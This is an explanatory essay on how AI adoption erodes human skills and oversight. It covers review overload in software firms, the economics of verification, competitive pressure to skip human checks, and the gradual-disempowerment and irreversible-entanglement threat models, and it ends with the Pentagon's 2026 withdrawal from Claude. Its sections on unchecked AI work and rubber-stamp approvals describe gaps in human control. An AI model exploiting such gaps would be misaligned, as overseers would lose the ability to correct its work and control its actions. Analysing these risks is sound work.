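Anthropic's trial with programmers is closer to professional work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had programmers learn an unfamiliar coding library (a set of ready-made functions) with or without AI help. Those with AI help understood the library less well afterwards and were not significantly faster on average. Programmers who asked the AI for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write the code.

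AI can also teach well. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a 2024 study of 274 learners in which mathematics help written by ChatGPT produced a learning gain of 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for learners without help. The gains from ChatGPT's help and from help written by human tutors did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

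*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies independently than doctors who trained conventionally. But the study included only six doctors and used existing records, so the two groups may have differed in talent or in the patients they saw.

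These results are compatible if learning depends on whether people do the thinking themselves. GPT Tutor made students attempt the problem, while GPT Base let them skip it. At work, people usually want the finished product, so an employee under time pressure has good reason to choose a tool like GPT Base. A company that wants its junior staff to learn may have to choose a tool like GPT Tutor for them and accept slower work.

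### When code arrives faster than people can review it

People can also stop checking without losing any skill. Programmers usually submit a software change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

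The company reached its target in the tenth month, by which time AI was writing about 90 per cent of the pull requests. The company then had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before (per cent) | By April 2026 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 68 |
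| Reviewed with a human-written comment | 39 | 21 |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19 | 84 |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The shares above therefore imply that the number with no human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99, while the number with a human-written comment rose from 39 to about 65.

The cause seems to have been volume, not excessive trust in AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to complete after the first human review.

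The company's quality measures showed no sign of damage. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that such measures miss some defects and reveal little about how hard the code will be to maintain. People also undo a change only after noticing a problem, so code with undetected faults counts as good. The study covers one company with an unlimited AI budget, and results may differ at firms with less money or older code.

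*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that heavy review loads can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Developers said that AI reviewers improved quality and speed, but those who used them did not report less difficulty keeping up. Overloaded teams may be the most likely to adopt AI reviewers, so this doesn't prove that the tools are useless. Some companies have abandoned human review altogether. StrongDM, a software company, instructs its agents that people must not review the code.

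Reviewing less code could eventually erode programmers' skills too. Programmers review code partly to learn how the rest of the product works, as He and colleagues point out. If nobody has read a third of the recent changes, the staff may struggle to repair the product when their AI tools are unavailable.

### The oversight paradox

The World Economic Forum article argues that better AI weakens human oversight. As a system improves, people hand it more work, so they get less of the practice they need to recognise its mistakes. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the article warns that this oversight may become a formality if the overseers can no longer do the work themselves.

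The article provides little evidence that overseers have lost this ability. It cites a test of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65 per cent, while the best models rose from 39 per cent in 2023 to roughly 94 per cent in 2026. This is evidence that AI has improved, but not that the experts have got worse. The article's example of a lawyer who loses her feel for contracts after two years of reviewing AI drafts is hypothetical. The article also says that in many cases today's overseers could no longer do the job without AI, but it gives no data.

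The experiments with students and programmers make the argument more convincing for people who never learned the work than for experienced professionals. The software company's experience suggests that oversight can also weaken within a year simply because there is too much to check.

Overseers don't always need to be able to do the work themselves, because in coding and mathematics a verifier can catch many of the mistakes. Deskilling matters more when people need judgement built through practice to notice a mistake, as when a buyer reads a broker's contract.

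### Which skills to keep, and whether practice keeps them

Losing a skill can be harmless. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe what they call skill reallocation. If software reliably spots growths, a doctor can spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They compare this to using calculators and autopilots, and think it becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong.

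This standard is reasonable but hard to meet, because a hospital has to know which skills it would need. The Polish study measured only one skill, so if doctors had become worse at spotting growths but better at choosing treatment, it would have recorded only the loss. A hospital may also not need every doctor to keep the old skill, as long as enough do and can reach patients in time.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice without it. Bainbridge similarly proposed in 1983 that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. She warned that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so training for such faults has to teach general problem-solving.

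Aviation is the usual example of such practice. The World Economic Forum article says that pilots must regularly fly without autopilot and calls for similar requirements for office workers, but it doesn't say how well this practice works. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite 2016 research in which heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual skills. A 2014 simulator study by Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well even when they seldom practised it, but that they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. If that pattern is general, requiring pilots to fly by hand for a few minutes may preserve only the skill least at risk, unless they must also navigate and diagnose faults themselves.

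In the Polish study, doctors did nearly half of their later colonoscopies (648 of 1,382) without AI. If the drop in detection was real, that much practice did not prevent it. Turning the AI off some of the time may therefore not be enough if people pay less attention when it is off. Practice might work better if someone measured the doctors' results and told them how they had done.

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning doctors who use AI to different amounts of unaided practice, with or without feedback, and comparing their detection rates on days without AI. Until someone runs such a trial, companies have little evidence for choosing a practice schedule. Four test days a year are probably too few to keep the furniture maker's staff good at placing orders. Buyers would get more practice if they each placed a few orders by hand every week, including some from unfamiliar suppliers,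 but this would use up some of the time the agent saves.

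## Why firms might come to depend on AI more

If the furniture maker's buyers place a few orders by hand every week, they keep their skills, but the company pays for hours of work that a rival could save. Premise 3 is that useful AI systems lead people and institutions to depend on them. In a competitive market, this dependence could develop even if managers know what they are giving up, because keeping a fallback may cost more than their firms can afford.

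### The cost of doing a task and the cost of checking it

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a model around two costs. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) The cost to automate is the cost of having AI do a task, and it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is the cost of having a person confirm that the result is right, and it depends on human time and experience, which grow much more slowly.

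In the simplest version of the model, each task has a number *i*, and a higher number means that the task is harder to automate. The two costs are

cost to automate = *i*/*K*

cost to verify = *wt*/*S*

Here *K* stands for computing power and knowledge together, *w* for the human wage, *t* for the time it takes to discover a mistake, and *S* for the checker's experience. A compiler reports a programming error within milliseconds, but a bad investment in a new company may take years to fail. Catalini and colleagues treat a long wait as expensive because the checker stays responsible for the result throughout. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee how a decision will turn out.

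A firm automates a task if AI costs less than a person. It can afford to check the result if checking costs less than its budget for that task. Automation is safe when a task meets both conditions and dangerous when it meets only the first. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. The verifiable share is the part of the AI's work that people can afford to check.

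Suppose a firm has 100 tasks and pays a person $100 to do each one. At first *K* is 0.5, so AI costs $2 for task 1 and $100 for task 50, and the firm automates the first 50. A mistake in task *n* takes *n* days to appear. If *S* is 40, checking costs $2.50 for task 1 and $100 for task 40. With a checking budget of $100 per task, the firm can check the first 40.

| Stage | Tasks AI does cheaply | Tasks people can afford to check | Gap, in tasks | Share of AI work people can check |
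|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80 per cent |
| AI becomes cheaper (*K* = 0.9) | 90 | 40 | 50 | 44 per cent |
| Staff also lose experience (*S* = 30) | 90 | 30 | 60 | 33 per cent |

The gap widens here even though the AI is no less accurate. In the model, harmful output is the volume of AI work, multiplied by the share that nobody can afford to check, multiplied by the share of that unchecked work that goes against what people intended. If 5 per cent of unchecked work goes against what people intended, 1,000 jobs at the first stage include 10 harmful ones, and 10,000 jobs at the third stage include about 333. The tenfold increase in volume alone would produce only 100 harmful jobs, and the rest result from a larger share of the work going unchecked.

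### Why leaving AI unchecked can pay

Suppose the furniture maker needs foam for its cushions. A buyer who deals only with known suppliers costs $100 an order and never buys unsafe foam. The purchasing agent costs $10 an order, but one batch in 100 is dangerously flammable and causes $20,000 of damage, or $200 an order on average. A laboratory test that would catch the bad batches costs $150.

Including all the damage, an order costs $100 with the buyer, $160 with the agent and a test, and $210 with the agent alone. If the company has to pay for all the damage, it keeps the buyer. But if injured customers can recover only a quarter of their losses, the untested agent costs the company $60 an order. The company saves $40 compared with using the buyer, while its customers lose $150. With these numbers, the company saves money by using the untested agent whenever it bears less than 45 per cent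 of the damage.

Catalini and colleagues call this hidden cost a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the bad output looks like good output until it fails. They add that firms also check too little because others benefit from their efforts. A company that develops a good foam test pays the full cost, but its competitors can copy the method. Strict liability, compulsory insurance and mandatory audit records would make firms bear more of the damage, which would give them more reason to check. In the foam example, full liability would bring the buyer back, so the outcome depends on the law as well as the technology.

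Adding learning turns this into a model of dependence. Staff gain experience by doing tasks or practising them, and lose a fixed fraction of it each year. If they gain 4 units a year from work and lose 10 per cent, their experience settles at 40. If AI takes over a quarter of that work, experience falls towards 30, as in the last row of the table, unless the firm adds a unit of practice each year. After seven years, experience would still be about 35, so the staff's ability to do the work without AI could decline for years before anyone noticed.

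Catalini and colleagues call the loss of entry-level work the "missing junior loop". They also describe a "codifier's curse", which affects people who are already experts. When a buyer investigates a broker, she produces a record that can train the agent to judge brokers. Training on such records reduces distribution shift and makes the agent more reliable, but it also removes a reason to employ her, so the firm can become more dependent on the agent.

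### Does checking have to take human time?

The model's main result depends on the assumption that cheaper computing lowers the cost of doing a task but not the cost of checking it. This is partly true by definition, because Catalini and colleagues count any check a machine can perform, such as a software test, as execution, and count only checks that still need a person as "verification". How many checks still need a person is an empirical question, and the model includes no estimate. The model also assumes, rather than derives, that people do less of the work as AI becomes able to do more.

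The role of experience is also less certain than the table implies, because Catalini and colleagues note that experts' pay may rise faster than their efficiency. If pay grew with the 1.5th power of experience, an expert with twice the experience would cost about 41 per cent more per check.

Firms can also use AI to check AI, which would lower the cost of checking as well as the cost of doing the work. Catalini and colleagues accept this but warn that the two systems may share blind spots. Suppose the purchasing agent gets 50 of 1,000 orders wrong. A second system that misses 20 per cent of mistakes leaves 10 bad orders. If it was trained on similar data and misses 90 per cent of this agent's mistakes, it leaves 45, while the company may still believe there are only 10. Their model represents this danger with a "correlation penalty", which they assume is much greater than 1 but do not measure.

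The penalty must vary widely between kinds of work. Burn tests on foam and proof checkers don't share a language model's blind spots. Catalini and colleagues themselves list protein folding and mathematical proofs as cases where people can check an answer without understanding how the AI found it.

AI can also direct human attention without replacing it. Suppose the furniture maker's buyer has time to check 100 of the 1,000 orders and spots 80 per cent of the mistakes in them. If she picks orders at random, about 5 will be bad and she will catch 4. If an AI checker picks 100 suspicious orders that include 40 of the 50 bad ones, she will catch 32, eight times as many in the same time. But nobody looks at the 10 bad orders the checker passed, and those are probably the ones least like either system's training data. The assumption about human time is therefore weak for familiar work but much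 stronger for work far from training.

There is some evidence of this at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the AI agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The paper concludes that human attention has become the bottleneck, as the model predicts.

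However, the staff responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so the effort needed for checking is not fixed. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. These figures come from one company that sells the AI it uses, and they don't measure how many mistakes the new tools catch.

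### The pressure from competitors

The competitive argument is that a firm which keeps a person in every decision will lose to one that does not. Suppose two furniture makers each take 10,000 orders a year. Firm A spends $150,000 a year on having people approve decisions. Firm B skips approvals and has a 5 per cent chance each year of a failure costing $4 million. That is an average loss of $200,000 a year, so approvals are the better policy on these numbers. But Firm B has a 77 per cent chance of getting through five years without a failure, and until one happens it can use the $150,000 it saves each year to cut prices, so Firm A may close first.

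The careless company's owners may even be acting rationally. If their company is worth only $2 million, they can't lose more than that, and someone else bears the rest of the loss. The risk therefore costs them $100,000 a year on average, which is less than approvals would cost.

Keeping a person on one step can also slow down the steps around it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps and finds evidence that the steps AI performs tend to occur in unbroken chains. A step is more likely to go to AI if the step next to it already has. In the model, a firm weighs the gains from specialisation against the cost of coordinating workers, so it may give AI a step that a person would do better. Competition could therefore push people out of decisions before AI is better at each one. If the firm then lost access to AI, it would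 lose the whole chain at once.

The argument is weaker if customers can tell careful firms from careless ones and will pay more for careful work. Catalini and colleagues expect careful work to lose out mainly where buyers can't tell the difference, and they expect some firms to compete by guaranteeing their results once failures become expensive. Speed also matters less when another step sets the pace. A workshop whose varnish takes two days to dry gains little from ordering timber in seconds. Even at Anthropic, which uses AI very heavily, agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person, according to Business Today. The company has not removed people from its decisions, though it has a strong incentive to reduce the waiting.

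Catalini and colleagues extend the argument to rival countries, which they expect to neglect safety to stay ahead. Their formula for a country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This leaves out the harm a country might suffer from its own unsafe systems, so under the formula a country gains from racing even when it has no rival. The formula therefore does little to support their conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. Other writers apply similar reasoning to whole societies under the name "gradual disempowerment", which the next section covers.

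### Losing knowledge that everyone shares

A firm's fallback also includes knowledge that it doesn't own. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) modelled how AI could erode such knowledge, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) summarises and criticises their paper. In their model, an AI agent can replace what people would have found out for themselves, but it adds nothing to the public stock of knowledge. If people readily cut back their own efforts, the stock can shrink to a low level and stay there. More accurate AI does not always leave people better off, because it can discourage the effort that maintains shared knowledge.

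For example, suppose furniture buyers warn each other about bad brokers on a public forum. Once AI purchasing agents choose the brokers for them, the buyers stop investigating and posting warnings. New brokers keep appearing, so the forum goes out of date, and agents that draw on it get worse. A small workshop that never adopted AI also loses the warnings, so one firm's adoption can weaken another firm's fallback.

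*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25 per cent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The decline fits the model, but it doesn't show that programmers collectively know less. They may have stopped posting questions that other users had already answered many times.

The paper also objects that nobody has measured how readily people cut back their efforts, although the result depends on it, and that people have long raised similar alarms about earlier technologies. Another objection is that the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge already looks too strong in mathematics, where AI systems have published new proofs that anyone can use. The assumption is more plausible for knowledge about brokers, which somebody has to collect from the world. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* concludes that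 the harm is credible but a catastrophe is not certain, and recommends better ways to pool knowledge that people have validated.

### When the remaining human work becomes more valuable

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) gives a reason to expect human work to become more valuable as AI spreads. In an O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, the qualities of the tasks in a job multiply, so one task done badly can ruin the whole product. As aleximas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, nobody wants a cook who follows only most of a recipe.

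In Gans and Goldfarb's model, workers have a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, they can spend more time on the others. Suppose a buyer has eight hours for finding suppliers and reading contracts. The quality of each task is the hours she spends on it divided by eight, and the quality of the whole job is the product of the two. With four hours on each, the quality of the whole is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If an agent takes over finding suppliers and does it at quality 0.5, no better than she did, she can spend all eight hours on contracts and reach quality 1, which doubles the quality of the whole to 0.5. If the agent improves to 0.9, her careful reading is worth more still, because its quality is multiplied by 0.9 instead of 0.5.

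Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, and that indices which add up the risk to each task will overstate how many workers AI displaces. This is a good objection to forecasts of mass unemployment, but it doesn't count against premise 3, because the agent can make the buyer's work more valuable and also make her more dependent on the agent. If the agent fails and nobody finds suppliers, the quality of the whole is zero, however well she reads contracts. If she goes back to dividing her day equally, quality returns to 0.25, or to only 0.125 if she has lost half her skill at finding suppliers. In that case her dependence is 0.375, more than the 0.25 that the agent added.

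Gans and Goldfarb also find that automation may be profitable only when a firm automates several tasks together. Dependence on AI could then rise in jumps, even if AI improves smoothly.

According to an older argument, human judgement is most valuable in situations unlike those in the data. Catalini and colleagues discuss a version by Agrawal and colleagues, who treat AI as a tool that replaces the effort of carrying out an idea but not the judgement needed to spot an opportunity. In that model, machines rely on judgements that someone specified in advance, so people remain more flexible. As AI improves, flexible judgement would become more valuable and full automation less likely.

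Catalini and colleagues reply that this advantage shrinks whenever experts' decisions become training data. They add that a person who can judge one agent's work can't judge the work of a hundred at once. The broker case suggests both arguments are partly right. The company needs a buyer's judgement for the first brokers, but much less of it once 500 such decisions have been recorded. Her judgement keeps its value only if new kinds of supplier appear faster than the company can turn her decisions into training data.

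The process may also take a long time to finish. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data from automated tasks helps to automate others. Even when the economy eventually automates everything, the share of tasks that people do declines as a power law. If that share were one divided by the number of years, for example, it would be 10 per cent after 10 years and still 1 per cent after 100. A firm may still come to depend on AI early, because it may lose its fallback for the first tasks long before AI can do the last ones.

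### What adoption and delegation figures measure

Adoption figures are the most familiar statistics on AI in business, but they don't show what firms would lose without AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) report results from a US Census question that put adoption among American firms at 18 per cent and, eight months later, at 22 per cent. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier.

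The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, comes closer to measuring reliance. It counts a conversation as automation if the user has Claude complete a task with little or no further input, and as augmentation if the two work on it together. In the first report, augmentation made up 57 per cent of use and automation 43 per cent, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025).

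The later reports don't show a simple move towards delegation. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation on the Claude.ai chat service had risen slightly since November 2025. Automation had fallen sharply among developers who build Claude into their own software, though their use remained far more automated than chat. People who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely to delegate whole tasks than newer users. In an earlier report, Anthropic found less automated use in countries where more people had adopted Claude.

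But these figures can miss people who move to a different product. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale of 1 to 5. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, another Claude product, mostly because people delegated more when doing the same kinds of task. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had a single human prompt. A writer who switches to Claude Code delegates more, but the chat figures show only one fewer collaborative conversation.

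How much someone delegates to Claude is also a poor measure of how much they depend on it. An editor who delegates an article she could write in a morning hardly depends on Claude, while someone who needs 13 rounds of discussion with it may be unable to write the article alone.

### Output and earnings

Output figures are a better guide to what firms would lose without AI because they measure its benefit, but they vary widely with what researchers count. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. If programmers kept all their old skills, losing AI would only undo the 30 per cent gain in releases, so an estimate based on coding activity alone could exaggerate their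 dependence sixfold.

Anthropic's own figures show a similar spread. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, code changes per engineer grew to about 5.1 times their earlier level, deals per salesperson to 1.7 times, and hires per recruiter to 1.4 times. A sale or a hire also needs another person to agree, and faster AI can do little about that. The O-ring model, in which the slowest or worst-performed task limits the whole output, predicts results of this kind.

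McKinsey found that the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent while use of agents grew. This is some evidence against the competitive argument, because a decisive advantage should show up in some firms' profits. However, competition can force firms to pass the gains to customers through lower prices, and a firm can depend on AI that has never raised its profits.

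### Hiring and the fallback

Hiring figures are more direct evidence of dependence, because a firm would fall back largely on people if its AI failed. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, only two companies said that AI had eliminated a role and cost someone a job, while about two-thirds had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. Nine had cut contracted work such as outsourced programming, and ten had hired more people because of AI. The sample was varied but not representative, and all the companies were Anthropic's customers.

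If a company keeps its staff but hires fewer newcomers, it at first retains nearly all the people who can do the work without AI, then loses them as they leave. The missing junior loop would begin this way. Anthropic fits the pattern, since junior staff fell from 27 to 9 per cent of its technical hires, according to Financial Express. But the company was growing and hired more technical staff overall, so the number of people who could do the work without AI may have risen.

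Evidence from the wider labour market points the same way. Catalini and colleagues cite work by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19 per cent. In the earlier work, the decline was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaced tasks, while employment held steady or grew where AI mostly assisted people. These figures measure current employment. Whether firms will lack experienced staff in ten years also depends on how they train the people they hire.

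Users report little loss of skill. In Anthropic's June survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 68 per cent said they were learning more with AI, and those who delegated most were about as likely to say so as the others. Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessments can't rule out skill erosion, and trials that tested people without AI found skill losses that did not show up in their results with AI.

The interviews also suggest why companies could find it difficult to stop using AI. Under30CEO reports that the most valuable uses of AI almost always required changes to processes, roles or reporting lines. A company that lost its AI would have to reverse those changes as well as replace the software. Some uses carry little of this risk. For example, one dental office has an AI agent answer late-night calls that used to go to voicemail, and the calls could go to voicemail again if the agent failed.

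A law firm in the same study had the opposite problem. Its junior lawyers got less practice at drafting because AI had begun to write first drafts of some documents, according to HeadTopics' Japanese summary of the interviews. The firm now has junior and senior lawyers correct the AI's drafts together, which restores some of the training but takes up senior lawyers' time. Correcting a draft is also different practice from writing one, and the juniors would have to write their own if the AI were unavailable.

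## Dependence in government, finance and other public institutions

If a public institution loses its AI and its staff can't do the work without it, people can't take a benefit claim or a criminal trial to another government, whereas a law firm's clients could hire another firm. The institution also can't close for a month to retrain its staff, because the law obliges it to keep paying benefits, holding trials and collecting taxes.

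### How a public institution's dependence differs from a firm's

Suppose a benefits office receives 2,000 claims a week. It used to employ 200 caseworkers, who each decided 10 claims a week. It now employs 40, and an AI system decides the other 1,600 claims. If the system fails, the staff can still decide 400 claims a week, so the backlog grows by 1,600 a week and reaches 19,200 after 12 weeks. Unlike the furniture maker, which could turn away orders until it caught up, the benefits office has to accept every claim, and many of the claimants need the money for rent.

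Because people can't leave, a public body can also repeat a mistake for years without losing customers. From 2015 to 2019, Australia ran an automated scheme called Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year and claimed money back if the average didn't match what the person had reported. This method didn't work for casual workers, whose hours varied from week to week. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI, but people would be just as unable to leave an AI caseworker with a similar fault.

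An official can also keep full legal authority over decisions while losing the ability to use it. Suppose the law requires a named official to approve every refusal of benefits, and an AI system sends her 400 refusals a day. In an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, she can review only 24 of them, or 6 per cent. She can still legally overturn any refusal, but her approval has become a formality without any change in the law.

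### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry from a single office to whole societies. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible protection may matter more: these systems need human labour and thought to run, so a system that treats people badly enough damages itself.

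| System | What it needs from people | How the need protects people | What changes if AI does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour, and spending paid for by wages | Firms have to pay workers and make what they will buy | Less money goes to workers, so firms have less reason to make what they want |
| Culture | Creating ideas and passing them on | Ideas that ruin a community tend to disappear with it | Harmful ideas can spread between AI systems |
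| State | Taxes, soldiers, police and officials | Governments need cooperation, and officials can refuse orders | Governments can raise money and enforce laws with fewer people |

AI could remove institutions' need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to compete with people at nearly all mental work, which would leave far fewer jobs to move to. Countries would adopt it to keep up with rivals, much as firms do. AI would also be better at pursuing whatever rewards already exist, including bad ones. For example, a harmful industry that now struggles to recruit could easily find competent AI workers.

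The protection people get from a government's dependence on their taxes could weaken. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from workers, and better schools would make workers 10 per cent more productive. The schools would bring in about $8 billion, so a government that cared only about revenue would still build them if they cost $3 billion. If AI companies later pay $90 billion and workers pay $10 billion, the same schools would bring in only about $1 billion. The government would then lose money on them and would build them only if it had another reason.

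Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. AI could reduce a government's dependence on people further than oil does, because an oil state still needs people in its police and army. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that abuses its power too much risks a coup or a revolt. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken these limits on its power. AI could also draft and interpret laws, which might become so complicated that people couldn't use them without AI.

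Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems may not correct each other, because influence between them can work in either direction. A state can regulate a market, but tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to shape both policy and public attitudes. A correction can also move the problem elsewhere. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they then depend for their living on a state that no longer relies on them for revenue.

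A milder possible outcome is relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer and enjoy better public services while losing their influence. In absolute disempowerment, the extreme version, people can't secure food, energy or basic freedoms. The milder version would be hard to notice because the usual measures, such as economic growth and crime, could all be improving. It could also happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying anyone.

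Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on history and economics, and they do not estimate how likely the outcome is. They note that labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so the best-known measure of people's economic importance has shown little sign of the change they fear. They propose better measures, such as AI's own share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions made mostly by AI, and the complexity of legislation.

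### Votes, property and AI representatives

The tax example assumes a government that cares only about revenue, but elected governments also care about votes. Pensioners pay relatively little tax on wages, yet politicians compete for their votes. Norway has drawn large revenues from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy. These cases are evidence against any claim that political rights depend only on labour. They are weaker evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' claim that the need for labour is one of several supports for those rights, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still needs Norwegians to staff its schools, courts and army.

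Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections could continue, but they expect voting to lose its effect if politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a similar process, where institutions keep their votes and budgets while people lose the expertise to challenge AI's decisions. In the simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with common safeguards. These numbers come from equations Sahoo chose, not from data on real institutions, so they aren't evidence of how long the process would take.

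People could also keep their influence by owning the companies and machines that replace their labour. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's counterexample of English landowners, who started the industrial revolution rich and powerful and still lost influence to entrepreneurs. But the landowners lost influence to other people and mostly stayed wealthy, so the comparison is better evidence that owners can fall behind than that they end up with nothing. Property also needs courts and police to enforce it, so shares are worth little to someone who can't get a court to recognise them.

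A more hopeful reply is that AI could represent people. An AI delegate could read a 2,000-page bill overnight, explain how it would affect a particular family and argue for that family's interests. Kulveit and colleagues include such delegates in their proposals, partly because a delegate could keep pace with other AI systems. But they argue that it is not enough for each AI system to do what its user wants. If a company's AI cuts labour costs and a ministry's AI raises revenue, both as instructed, the combined result may be something hardly anybody would have chosen.

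Delegates would help most with problems of understanding and coordination, such as when a million people want the same change and don't know how to get it. They would help less if people had nothing to bargain with, just as a good lawyer can't do much for a client with no rights. Votes and property would give delegates some leverage, and delegates could make votes and property more effective. Whether all three would survive probably depends on who enforces the law. As long as governments need human judges, soldiers and police, one that ignored an election would have to persuade many people to go along with it.

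### Self-reinforcing dependence and irreversible entanglement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a related loss of control in three stages. The first is self-reinforcing dependence, in which AI speeds up work until people need more AI to keep up. The second is irreversible entanglement, in which people lose the skills to run essential services themselves, and shutting down the AI would cut off their livelihoods. The third is cession of authority, in which governments leave their defence to automated systems because an army without such systems would lose.

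Both papers describe how people could gradually lose control through decisions that each seem sensible, without any AI seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will no longer have a reason to serve people, even if somebody could easily switch the AI off. Hendrycks and colleagues instead worry that switching it off will become too disruptive, however well it serves people. They compare AI with power grids, which almost everyone is glad to depend on.

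"Irreversible" here means very expensive to reverse, not impossible. Suppose a faulty system in a country's tax service does $2 billion of damage a year and would otherwise run for another five years. If replacing it costs $3 billion, the government should replace it to avoid $10 billion of damage. But if the tax service has come to depend on the system and has lost its staff and records, so that replacement costs $30 billion, the government does better to put up with the damage.

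Hendrycks and colleagues offer no measurements showing that such costs keep rising. They also recommend that states adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully bring AI into military command, since a state that abstained would fall behind. That advice follows from their view of rivalry between states, but it would deepen the dependence they warn about. They list keeping meaningful human control over military command among the remaining hard problems.

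### The Pentagon's withdrawal from Claude

In 2026 the American government ordered its military to give up Claude, an AI model the military was using in a war. Claude had been the first model approved for classified military networks, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted that the military not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

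On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out, as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. A Pentagon memo dated 6 March gave military commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and allowed exemptions only for critical work with no viable alternative, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

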